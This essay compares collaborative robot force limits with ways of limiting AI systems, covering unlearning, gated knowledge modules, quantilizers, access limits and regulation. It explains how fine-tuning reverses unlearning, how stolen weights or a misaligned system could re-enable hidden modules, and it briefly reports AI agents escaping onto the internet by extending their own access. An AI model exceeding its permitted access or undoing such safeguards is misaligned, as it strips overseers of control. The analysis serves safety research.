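Developers would find it more convenient to train a model on everything and remove the dangerous knowledge afterward. Researchers call this removal *unlearning*. The usual benchmark method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), retrains the model so that dangerous subjects produce meaningless internal signals, while its processing of other subjects stays roughly the same.

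Unlearning results look good at first, but training the model again can reverse them. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that training a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, on as few as 10 unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites tests in which attackers recovered more than 88% of what the best methods had supposedly removed. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia test, the attacker needed 13 million tokens to undo RMU and at least 85 million to undo filtering.

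A safeguard can fail without any attack. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a company might when adapting a model to its own business. The circuit-breaking safeguard quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge that had been filtered out. The survey concludes that unlearning mostly hides knowledge instead of removing it, which makes it similar to a software cap on a strong robot arm.

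*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) deliberately hides hazardous knowledge by training a model to give hazardous answers only after a special marker and to refuse the same questions without it. Nobody uses the marker in normal operation, and the model never learns to write it. This lets the model still answer harmless questions that are close to hazardous ones. But the model still has all the knowledge, and someone with the weights could presumably put the marker back.

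### Systems without goals

Another way to weaken a system is to build it without long-term goals of its own. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that society could get the benefits of very advanced AI from a large collection of *services*, each of which does one bounded job with a set amount of time and resources. One service might translate a document, another might design a chip, and a third might test the design. Together, the services could do almost anything people asked, including developing new services, but none of them would pursue such a goal.

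*Safe AIs through engineering principles* gives a hardware example of such a bottleneck. If engineers ever build microscopic robots that can copy themselves, they could keep the blueprints on a large computer and give each robot too little memory to hold them. Then no malfunction would let a robot reproduce on its own. Few proposals for AI are as similar to using a weak motor, because the lack of memory limits the robot whatever its program does.

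Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed something less modular in 2025. Their *Scientist AI* would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that fit the available data, and another would use them to answer questions. In simplified form, the probability of an answer is

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question, data})=\sum_{\text{theories}}P(\text{theory}\mid\text{data})\;P(\text{answer}\mid\text{theory, question}).$$

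Because the sum covers all the plausible theories, the system's predictions should be uncertain wherever the theories disagree. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the system as a guardrail for ordinary AI agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and a simple program would block any action above a set threshold. This is a form of oversight, but it works before the action and doesn't depend on people reacting in time.

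However, anybody can turn such a question-answering system into an agent. A short program could query it for the command a skilled hacker would most likely type next, run that command, report the result and repeat. Together, the system and the program pursue a goal, even though the system alone still has none. Drexler's services have the same weakness, because a user can connect the planning service to the services that act.

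If developers can train an AI system to have no goals, that could protect people from the system's own ambitions. It does little against hostile users unless someone also restricts what they can ask and what they can connect to the answers. There are also strong commercial reasons to build the loop, which the next section covers.

### Optimizing less hard

The closest mathematical match to a force limit is the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed in 2015. It addresses the problem that designers can rarely write down everything they care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI system tasked with making money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash. An agent that looks for the highest-scoring action may find one that scores well because the designers left something out.

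The designers give each action $a$ a score $U(a)$. The base distribution $D(a)$ is the probability that a trusted person would take that action. A quantilizer with setting $q$ ranks the actions by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction $q$ of the base distribution, and picks one of these at random in proportion to $D$. With $q=0.1$, it picks from the highest-scoring tenth of what the person might have done. With $q=1$, it imitates the person. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary maximizer, though only among actions the person might have taken.

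*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal of limiting a system with the example of a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. An apple picked at random is very likely safe, even if we can't vouch for any particular one. But someone who searches as hard as possible for the apple with the highest score might end up with the rotten one.

The guarantee takes two lines to prove. Let $c(a)\ge 0$ be the harm that action $a$ does and that the score leaves out. An action that the quantilizer keeps has its probability multiplied by at most $1/q$, and an action that it discards has probability zero. Writing $Q(a)$ for the quantilizer's probability of choosing $a$, we have

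$$Q(a)\le\frac{D(a)}{q}\quad\text{for every action }a,$$

and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a\frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times what we would expect from the person. Suppose that the trusted person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe with a given decision, and that $q=0.01$. The quantilizer's chance is then at most

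$$\frac{10^{-6}}{0.01}=10^{-4},$$

or one in ten thousand. It reaches that figure only if all the catastrophic actions score in the top 1%. A maximizer would cause the catastrophe for certain if the highest-scoring action happened to be a catastrophic one.

The proof doesn't use the score $U$, so the bound would still hold if the designers had made any mistake in $U$, or if an enemy had written it. A force limit has the same advantage. Taylor also proved that for a given bound of this type, no other method achieves a higher expected score.

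*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports the idea that weaker optimization can be better. It shows that a capable enough agent that maximizes an imperfect goal will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an astronomical amount of information about what they want. People would do better with an agent that ignored the goal. But if the designers constrain the agent's capability enough, the same imperfect goal becomes useful. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. The theorem applies to idealized agents and doesn't specify the right level of capability, but it gives a reason to limit capability even when nobody can fix the goal.

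### Where the quantilizer's guarantee runs out

The bound applies to a single decision. If an agent makes many decisions, and each carries the full risk independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is as follows:

| Decisions | Trusted person | Quantilizer, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |

A limit on an AI agent may become less reliable over many decisions, and a busy agent might make 10,000 in a day. A force limit doesn't have this problem, because a thousand harmless bumps don't add up to a broken rib.

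The risk is greater for plans with several steps. If the trusted person would take each step of a five-step harmful plan 1% of the time, they would complete the plan once in ten billion attempts. But if each step in turn scores highest, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ always completes the plan. The factor of $1/q$ applies at each step, which makes the whole plan $100^5$, or ten billion, times more likely.

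The agent could avoid this by quantilizing once over complete plans, but then it would have to find the best 1% of everything a person might do over the whole period. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* shows that in a simplified setting with repeated decisions, a computer can find the right strategy almost as easily as an ordinary optimal one. The method assumes that the hidden harm in each round is independent of the harm in the others, which seems least likely to hold for a plan whose steps are harmful only in combination.

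The guarantee also depends on whether an action's hidden effects can make it far better or far worse than its score suggests. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when an action can be far worse than its score suggests but not far better. If hidden effects can be very good but only mildly bad, maximizing or imitating gives a better guarantee. If they have no limit in either direction, only imitation gives any guarantee. A companion post, *When to use quantilization*, places the work of fully general autonomous agents, the ones people most want to limit, in this last group because its consequences can spread indefinitely.

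Carey tried the method on three simple games with misleading scores. In video pinball, for instance, a program can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table. In all three games, quantilizers did better than maximizers at what the designer really wanted. They did clearly better than plain imitation in one game, at the strictest setting, and somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only game to which the guarantee applied. The networks were small and learned from at most a few thousand demonstrations, so the results are better evidence about the difficulty of building a quantilizer than about the theory.

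Developers already use a relative of the quantilizer. When they train a language model with reinforcement learning, they usually penalize it for drifting away from a base model that only predicts text. The standard measure of drift, *KL divergence*, averages the logarithm of the ratio $Q(a)/D(a)$ over the actions that the new model takes. A quantilizer caps the ratio itself, and the difference is larger than it sounds. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ has a KL divergence of about $\ln 100\approx 4.6$. An agent that may drift by the same amount on average could take a one-in-a-million catastrophic action 38% of the time, because

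$$0.38\,\ln\frac{0.38}{10^{-6}}+0.62\,\ln\frac{0.62}{1-10^{-6}}\approx 4.6.$$

It behaves normally the rest of the time, which keeps the average down. The quantilizer could take that action at most 0.01% of the time.

Both methods need a trustworthy base distribution, which designers would have to learn from examples of human behavior. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the base model is an ideal predictor of a trusted person, a limit on KL divergence no longer reliably controls an advanced agent. A good predictor is uncertain about what the person would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it gives some probability to strange actions, which the agent can exploit. Errors in the learned model also weaken the quantilizer's guarantee. If the model puts the risk of catastrophe at one in ten thousand when the real person's risk is one in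 a million, the quantilizer's bound rises from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimization for another reason. It predicts a significant loss of performance, because the method restricts all of an agent's planning and not only the dangerous part. It treats shortening the planning horizon as more promising. In *myopic* training, the agent learns only from outcomes within a limited time, and people or other overseers approve its steps, so it has no incentive to set up an elaborate scheme that would benefit it only later.

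A quantilizer also can't protect people from a user who controls it, because $q$ is a number in a program and the user can change it. For misaligned systems, the theorem applies only to a program that actually ranks actions and samples from them. Current AI agents are trained networks, and nobody can yet check that a network isn't searching for high-scoring actions in some other way. The quantilizer's limit has the same mathematical form as a force limit, but engineers can't yet build it into an AI agent the way they can limit a machine's force through its motor.

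### Limiting power instead of capability

Narayanan and Kapoor think people worry too much about AI systems' capability and too little about their power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that people can let AI systems become more capable and still decide how much power to give them. For example, a brilliant adviser with no budget or keys to the building can't do much without somebody's cooperation.

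In practice this means limiting access. A long-standing rule in computer security, called *least privilege*, is to give each user or program only the permissions its task requires (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*). Under this rule, an agent that schedules meetings can read a calendar but not the payroll. Newton lists other access limits that could follow from the discussions at the Curve conference, such as restrictions on how much computing a system can use, on how many copies of itself it may run, and on the use of frontier models for AI research.

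Some access limits do what a force limit does, while others only buy time. Suppose that $N$ copies of an agent each take $r$ actions an hour, that each action can cost at most $c$, and that overseers need $T$ hours to notice and stop them. The loss is at most

$$H = N\,r\,c\,T.$$

If 100 agents each take 60 actions an hour and each action loses $50, they lose $300,000 an hour, or $1.2 million if the overseers take four hours to stop them. Halving the number of copies or the rate of actions halves the loss, but the total still depends on $T$, so the overseers still have to act in time. A shared spending cap of $20,000 limits the loss to that amount whatever $T$ is. The agents would reach the cap after four minutes, and the loss would be the same if nobody noticed for a week.

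A spending cap only limits harm that an agent has to spend money to cause. An agent with permission to delete files can destroy a company's records without spending anything, so someone has to anticipate each type of harm and set a limit for it.

Access limits are arguably a closer counterpart to force limits than limits on the model's capability are. A robot consists of an arm and a controller, and a force limit restricts only the arm. Even if the most capable AI system in the world controlled a Class I arm, the weakest category, the arm couldn't push with more than 50 newtons. An AI agent's equivalent of an arm is the tools, accounts and network connections through which it acts. Restricting those doesn't make the model less capable, just as limiting a motor doesn't change the planning software.

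One weakness of the comparison is that no plan can make a motor stronger, whereas a capable model may find a way to extend its own access, as the OpenAI agents that got out onto the internet in July 2026 did. The barriers around an AI system are mostly software that people wrote, with flaws that a better programmer can find. An access limit therefore works only while the system is unable or unwilling to break it, and developers have to strengthen the barriers as models improve. They can make the limit more like a motor's by placing it where the model can't rewrite it. A $20,000 payment limit enforced on the bank's computers is harder to get around than one written into the agent's own software, and a missing network cable is harder to get around than either.

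The other weakness is that an AI system can do harm through its answers alone. A chatbot with no tools, money or network access can still explain how to make a nerve agent, and a user can carry out the instructions. Restricting the model's own access doesn't prevent this, and once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't restrict its access at all.

The better comparison therefore depends on the threat. For an agent that might act badly by itself, access limits are closer to physical force limits, as long as someone outside the system enforces them. To stop a hostile user who needs only information, the model has to lack the knowledge or refuse to share it, and it resembles a weak motor only if it truly lacks the knowledge.

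### A weaker model for the public

Developers can also decide who gets which model. Newton mentions rules against deploying models above a certain capability level, and suggests something like this is arguably already happening with Anthropic's public Fable model and its restricted Mythos model.

Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with filters added, so releasing it to the public was like putting a strong robot behind a guard rather than building a weaker one. Anyone who got past the filters would have been talking to Mythos 5.

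To give the public a model that really is weaker, a company could train a separate version on filtered data, but each additional version would need its own expensive training run. Roland and colleagues, who include two Anthropic researchers, offer a cheaper method. They add small modules to each layer of a network, one for each sensitive subject, and train each module mainly on text about its subject. The output of a layer is

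$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the main part of the layer, $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is either 1 or 0. The main part is always on. For a vaccine laboratory, the company sets the virology module's $m_i$ to 1, and for everyone else it sets it to 0.

The team tested this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Switching off a module worked about as well as never training the model on that subject, before and after a simulated attacker tried to retrain it. One training run could supply five versions of the model, which would otherwise have required five separate runs. The pattern held for models with up to 5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The attacker had only about half a million tokens of text, and Roland and colleagues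 expect that one with much more data or computing power could recover part of the missing knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest an even simpler arrangement, in which a company trains one filtered model and connects it to a database of sensitive research only for trusted users. This makes use of the main weakness of filtering, which is that a filtered model can still use facts it is given.

With either method, ordinary users would get a system that lacks the knowledge, so tricking it with a prompt would gain them little. The protection is weaker against anyone inside the company. A thief who copies the full set of weights gets every module and can switch them all on by changing a few zeros to ones. A misaligned system that gains control of the computers it runs on can do the same.

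## Does limiting power make a system less useful?

A company that gives the public a weaker model makes the same kind of choice as a factory that buys a weaker robot arm, and both lose some usefulness. Engineers have measured this loss for robots in seconds and kilograms. Nobody has a comparable measurement for AI, but there is some evidence about what buyers pay for.

### What a force limit costs in a factory

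The most direct loss is speed. In *Safe physical HRI*, Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019) used a KUKA arm whose tip moves at up to 1 m/s. From ISO's pressure limit for the chest, they calculated that the arm could safely touch someone at 0.50 m/s, and they set it to 0.42 m/s to be cautious. At that setting, every movement takes 2.4 times as long as it would at full speed.

A factory seldom loses that much, because an arm also spends time gripping parts and waiting for other machines, and often nobody is within reach. Let $p$ be the share of a normal cycle that the arm spends moving, and $f$ the share of cycles in which somebody is nearby. If the arm slows down only for those cycles, the average cycle time grows by a factor of

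$$1+f\,p\left(\frac{v_{\text{full}}}{v_{\text{limited}}}-1\right).$$

If an arm moves for half of each cycle and always runs slowly, the cycle takes 69% longer. If it slows down only when somebody is near, and somebody is near a tenth of the time, the cycle takes 7% longer on average.

Svarny and colleagues tried five arrangements on a mock task in which a person kept reaching in to swap an object. In the fastest one, the robot arm ran at full speed until the person came within 1.33 m, then slowed to 0.42 m/s, and stopped only if the person's head came within 0.60 m. The time saved depends on a sensor, though, and their depth camera had no safety rating. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a related method, developed in a working factory, that maps where operators stand and sizes the safety zone accordingly.

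Stopping can cost more than slowing down. Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024), in *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, covered a Universal Robots arm with touch-sensitive skin and ran it through a task in which it hit three hanging buckets of stones and a force gauge on the table. Under one rule, common in industry, the arm stopped for a second at every touch. Under the other, software estimated the force of each collision and stopped the arm only if the estimate exceeded ISO's limit for the back of the hand. These are the average times for the task:

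| Speed of the arm | Stops at every touch | Stops only above the force limit |
|---|---|---|
| 400 mm/s | 21 s | 6.3 s |
| 600 mm/s | 14.5 s | 8 s |

The slower arm finished first under the second rule. Most of its impacts stayed below the limit, so it stopped about once per run, while the faster arm stopped four times. The slower arm would save much less time in a real factory, where an arm rarely hits anything. Still, the result suggests that limiting force can take less time than stopping, because a robot whose impacts are known to be mild doesn't have to stop for each one.

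It is harder to tell how much the limit itself slows a robot. Rustler and colleagues report that ISO's formula would hold their robot arm to 260 mm/s for brief contact, and conclude that the formula greatly overestimates the force. But with their inputs, the formula gives 260 mm/s for a hand that can't recoil, and about 510 mm/s for an arm that can recoil and has a mass of 5.6 kg, the same as their buckets. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) reports that forces measured with the same model of robot arm fall with distance from the robot's base and with height above the table. A single speed for the whole workspace is therefore too slow in some places and may be dangerous in others.

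Limiting force also reduces how much a robot can carry. According to SwRI, a research institute in Texas, collaborative robots usually carry 5 to 15 kg, while some conventional ones carry more than 1,000 kg. Holding up 15 kg takes 147 N, which happens to be close to the 140 N that ISO allows for clamping a chest. *How to choose between collaborative and traditional industrial robots*, a guide from Universal Robots, which makes force-limited arms, recommends considering a conventional robot for loads above 16 kg, a reach above 1.3 m, or high-volume work faster than 1 m/s.

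### Who buys the weaker robots

Sales give a rough idea of how much factory work fits under these limits. Plastech's *Automotive leads new installs* gives figures from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body:

| Year | Collaborative robots installed | Share of new industrial robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | just over 11,000 | 2.8% |
| 2023 | over 57,000 | over 10% |
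| 2024 | over 64,500 | nearly 12% |

IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports more than 600,000 total robot installations in 2025 but doesn't give a separate figure for collaborative robots. A market forecast in *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* put collaborative robots at just under 10% of shipments that year and 16% by 2030.

Collaborative robots are more popular in North America. RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Orders Grow 6.6% in 2025* (2026) reports that they made up 19.6% of robots ordered in 2025 but only 10.7% of the revenue. The average price was therefore about $33,000 for a collaborative robot and $68,000 for any other robot.

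Roughly nine in ten buyers worldwide still choose a robot without force limits. This figure doesn't measure exactly how much the limits reduce a robot's usefulness, since people also buy collaborative robots because they are cheap and easy to program, and some owners run them behind fences anyway. But it shows that the market for the weaker machines is growing without their replacing the strong ones.

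Limiting a robot's force is tolerable because a lot of work needs little force. Automation Magazine reports that material handling and assembly brought in about half of the revenue from collaborative robots in 2024. Pressing a connector into a circuit board or taking a finished part out of a lathe usually requires a few dozen newtons, and a robot that could push ten times harder wouldn't do it any better. Heavy work, such as moving car bodies, can go behind a fence because nobody needs to stand next to the robot. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* concludes that for faster work it will often be better to keep people and robots apart than to limit force.

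Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory for the safety of AI-controlled robots, are less satisfied with this division. They argue that most tasks involving contact now require fences or similar equipment, which prevents the flexible cooperation that smarter robots would make possible. They have a point about tasks that need both strength and closeness, such as lifting patients out of bed, which a robot can't do from behind a fence.

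### Humanoid robots need the strength

Humanoid robots are meant to work in places built for people, so they can't rely on fences to keep people away, and they can't be very weak either. A 70 kg robot needs about 690 N of force just to stand on one leg, as it must during each step when it walks. That is five times the force ISO allows for clamping a person's chest.

Size makes matters worse. If we scale a robot up without changing its proportions, its mass grows with the cube of its height $L$. A limb that swings at the same rate of rotation has a speed proportional to $L$, so its kinetic energy is

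$$E_{\text{swing}}\propto L^3\times L^2=L^5.$$

Doubling the height multiplies the energy by 32. The energy of a fall is $mgh$, where $h$ is the height of the center of mass, and grows as $L^4$. For a 70 kg robot with its center of mass 0.9 m up,

$$E_{\text{fall}}=70\times 9.8\times 0.9\approx 620\text{ J}.$$

In the earlier example of an arm touching a chest at the force limit, the chest absorbed 1.6 J. A person under a falling robot would absorb only part of its energy, but even 1% would be about four times as much.

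A two-legged robot can also fall when somebody cuts the power, because it has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright. A robot arm on a bench can lock its brakes and hold its position. For a two-legged robot, then, the usual last resort of switching the machine off creates a new hazard. Getting low first can reduce it. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a humanoid from Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes around the corner, which leaves it a much shorter distance to fall. This is still the stopping method and not a force limit, because the robot has to detect the person and kneel in time.

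China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect in April 2027, include both a speed limit and a minimum for strength. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that they advise a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, and that a robot for heavy work should be able to move at least 15 kg. The strength requirement is the reverse of a force limit. E Lei, whose organization led the drafting of the part on motion control, calls the performance figures a floor and not a ceiling. Even 0.5 m/s is not obviously safe. If a 70 kg robot hit someone's chest as one rigid block, the limit under ISO's formula would be only 0.35 m/s. A real humanoid has joints that give way, so the force would probably be lower, but someone would have to measure it.

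The international standard, ISO 25785-1, is still some way from completion. BSI, the British standards body, published the case for writing it. The main robot standard doesn't cover the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance, and the standard for personal-care robots doesn't apply in factories. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, reports that drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That would mean completion in mid-2028. The standard was still a working draft in January 2026, according to Sharif's *Rethinking robotic safety* (2026). It has since become a committee draft.

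The ISO standard covers only industrial workplaces closed to the public, which excludes homes, and leaves the integration of these robots into particular applications to a second part. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that, according to a September guide for manufacturers, ISO had published none of five texts meant to cover humanoids and legged robots. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, so manufacturers will have to show without these texts that their robots are safe. According to the market forecast mentioned above, users of two-legged robots currently bear the risk of falls themselves.

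Some designers of home robots have settled for weaker machines instead. Hello Robot's Stretch is a pole on a wheeled base with one thin telescoping arm. It weighs about 24 kg, lifts about 2 kg, and stays where it is if it loses power. It can fetch a bottle or pull open a drawer, but it can't climb stairs or carry a full laundry basket. The company 1X kept the legs on its home robot, NEO, but cut the weight to about 30 kg. By the same calculation, a fall would release about 265 J, which is less than half as much as for the 70 kg robot but could still injure someone. A weak home robot can be useful, but at present it probably can't do everything a person does around the house.

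### When the useful ability is the dangerous one

A robot arm can pack boxes without being strong enough to break a rib, but an AI system that repairs security flaws in software first has to find them, as an attacker does. A limit that prevented AI systems from finding flaws would therefore prevent the repairs too. In 2025 DARPA, the US defense research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws. The systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used programs and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

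It isn't clear which side such a limit would help. Suppose that a program has ten flaws and that the best available AI tool finds each one with probability $p$. The defender searches first and repairs whatever turns up. Then an attacker searches with an equally good tool. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender missed it and the attacker finds it, which has probability $p(1-p)$, so the chance of getting at least one is

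$$1-\bigl[1-p(1-p)\bigr]^{10}.$$

| Chance that the tool finds a given flaw | Attacker's chance, defender searched first | Attacker's chance, nobody made repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 61% | 65% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 61% | about 100% |
| 99% | 9.5% | about 100% |

If the defender is diligent, very weak tools and very strong ones are equally safe, and a cap in the middle is the worst choice. If the defender never makes repairs, every increase in capability helps the attacker. Real defenders fall somewhere in between, since companies often take months to install fixes. In the model, the two searches are independent, but similar tools would probably miss the same flaws, which favors the defender. Physical force limits are simpler because reducing an arm's strength makes it safer at every level.

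Useful and dangerous abilities overlap less in some fields than in others. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues kept their other abilities, and a model that lacks information about enhancing viruses can still help with tax returns and even most of medicine. Virologists would lose useful help, but there are few enough of them that a company could check who they are. The two kinds of ability are much harder to separate in computer security, because finding a flaw uses the same general coding skill that programmers pay for.

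Alt and colleagues mention a robotics example in which making a model reason explicitly about safety made it safer but substantially less capable on IS-Bench, a test of AI systems that plan household tasks.

### Tools and agents

The last section described AI systems that only answer questions and leave it to people to act. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such *tool AIs* will lose out to *agent AIs*, which act on their own. His argument is economic and has two parts.

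Requiring human approval makes an AI system less useful partly because people are slow. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the system needs five seconds for each. On its own, it finishes in about 8 minutes. If a person spends 30 seconds approving each step, the task takes about 58 minutes, and doubling the system's speed would save only about 4 minutes. As AI gets faster, waiting for people takes up a larger share of the total time.

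Gwern argues that AI agents will be better than systems that can't act, even at answering questions, because thinking well involves choosing actions. A system that can decide which document to read next, which calculation to run, or when to stop and check its work will learn more and make fewer mistakes than one that can only respond to what it is given. If this is right, taking away a system's ability to act also makes it worse at answering questions.

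Developments since then support the second part. OpenAI's o1 outperformed GPT-4o mostly because reinforcement learning had trained it to work through problems in steps. Later models also search the web and run code before they answer.

Buyers have been moving toward agents too. Anthropic's *Economic Index* (September 2025) found that the share of conversations where people handed Claude a complete task instead of working on it together rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, 77% of use was some form of automation. The figures cover one company's customers, many of them programmers, and people still took part in the work in most ordinary conversations.

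Customers tend to want the best model available. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, based on a survey of technical leaders, found that 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier in the past year, while only 11% had changed suppliers. A month after Claude Sonnet 4 came out, 45% of Anthropic's customers were using it, and the share using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fallen from 83% to 16%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has a reason to emphasize this. But *State of AI* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It studied usage on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between hundreds of models, and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Programming's share of the text processed grew from about 11% to more than half during the year.

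If these buyers care about quality and hardly at all about price, an AI company that caps its models' capability can expect to lose many of them to one that doesn't. The evidence fits Gwern's prediction, though it dates from 2025, before models could work on their own for days, and it covers software developers better than any other group.

### How far a cheap or narrow model will go

The same OpenRouter study also contains evidence for the other side. Models with downloadable weights, which were usually somewhat behind the best, handled about a third of the traffic. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at Nvidia examined three open-source agent programs and estimated that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the requests those programs send to large ones. Much of what an agent does is routine, such as filling in a form or picking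 the right command from a list. The percentages are the researchers' judgments, not test results. But small models keep getting better, since the cost of any given level of capability falls steeply every year.

A count of requests may also exaggerate how much capability people would be willing to give up. Collaborative robots' share of North American robot orders was nearly twice their share of the value of those orders. Similarly, small models might handle most of an agent's requests while most of the value comes from the few hard steps they can't do.

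Specialized systems avoid this problem when the hard step is the one they were built for. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. It has produced more than 200 million predicted structures, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It is this useful with almost no general ability, and it can't write a phishing email or plan anything. AlphaFold is the best evidence that limiting AI needn't mean giving up its most valuable results.

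A narrow system can still be dangerous. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, describes what happened when they changed a program for finding medicines to reward toxic molecules instead of penalizing them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The program could only suggest molecules, and someone would still have had to make them. The danger of a narrow system is also easier to describe than that of a general model. A regulator who knows that a program designs molecules knows what to worry about, but nobody knows this for a general model.

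### Light assembly and fences for AI

A task resembles light assembly if a model well below the dangerous level does it about as well as a much stronger one. Transcribing a meeting, sorting invoices, translating a washing machine manual and answering questions about a train timetable probably qualify, and much office work might too. An easy test is to give both models the task and have someone judge the results without knowing which model produced which. If the judge can't tell the results apart, limiting capability doesn't make the system less useful for that task.

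Searching an operating system for flaws, designing a new virus-based vaccine or running a long research project is more like lifting an engine. The equivalent of a fence here would be to run the strong model on isolated computers, for vetted users, and let only finished work out. Anthropic's restricted Mythos models are a partial example, because the company chooses who may use them but their answers still go out to those users.

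The comparison with a factory is awkward when it comes to outputs. A fence around a welding robot works because the robot's force stays inside and the car body that comes out is harmless. The output of a fenced AI system may itself be dangerous, for instance a program with a hidden flaw, so something weaker and better understood needs to inspect it before it leaves. This is easy for a mathematical proof, because a simple program such as Lean can check every step, no matter how clever or ill-intentioned the system that wrote it. It is feasible for a short software patch, which people can read and test. Clinical trials can partly check a drug, at great expense. Nobody has a reliable way to check a million lines of code or advice on how to run a company.

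General-purpose assistants fit neither category. Like humanoid robots, they are supposed to do everything, in direct contact with the public, and people pay for them partly because nobody has to decide in advance how much strength a task will need. A company could send easy requests to a weak model and hard ones to a strong model behind a fence, but many of the hard requests would then take hours or days to pass inspection, and some would never pass.

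## Do limits hold when developers compete?

A company that makes customers wait days for an answer will lose some to a company that answers immediately. Robot makers face similar pressure, because a faster arm finishes more parts per hour. For them, however, the law, insurers and courts all counter that pressure.

### What keeps robot makers within the limits

The European Union's Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive in January 2027. Anyone who sells a robot in the EU has to assess its risks, keep a technical file, declare that it meets the regulation's safety requirements and attach the CE mark. The regulation doesn't set force limits in newtons. But if a manufacturer follows a standard that the EU has formally recognized for this purpose, the authorities presume that the robot meets the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer that doesn't follow the standard has to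 show some other way that the robot meets those requirements.

National authorities can order an unsafe machine off the market. Importers share responsibility for safety, so a robot arm from China has to meet the same requirements as one from Germany. Most manufacturers are allowed to assess their own machines, but an independent body has to check safety components whose behavior evolves through machine learning.

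The United States has no federal regulation specifically for robots, but OSHA can cite an employer for failing to keep a workplace free of recognized serious hazards, and it can use published standards as evidence that the industry recognizes a hazard. In Germany, accident insurers pay for injured workers' treatment and pensions, which gave them a good reason to fund the pain tests in Mainz.

Lawsuits add to the pressure. In 1979, a robot at a Ford plant in Michigan struck and killed Robert Williams, a worker who had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts. It was clear who had died and which machine had killed him, and in 1983 a jury awarded his family $10 million against the robot's manufacturer.

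Liability works less well for the harms that people fear most from AI. If an AI system helps somebody start an epidemic, the victims may be on another continent and unable to trace the cause. The damage may also be larger than anything the company could pay. If a catastrophe has probability $p$ and would cost society $H$, and the company is worth $W$, the most it can expect to pay is

$$p \times \min(H, W).$$

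If a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, society's expected loss is $100 billion, but the company's is only $10 billion, because it can't lose more than it is worth. A $50 billion safety measure that removed the risk would be worth its cost to society but not to the company.

A force limit also protects the people near a robot regardless of what other factories do. If a competitor buys a stronger arm, nobody at the first factory is in more danger. But when an AI developer limits its own model, a rival's unlimited model could still cause the epidemic the limit was meant to prevent. This is probably the main way competition weakens the analogy.

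Even robot limits come under pressure when a new market opens. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California in November 2025. He alleges that Figure fired him after he warned executives that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that one malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. The complaint also alleges that Figure gutted a safety plan after showing it to investors who then funded the company. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance.

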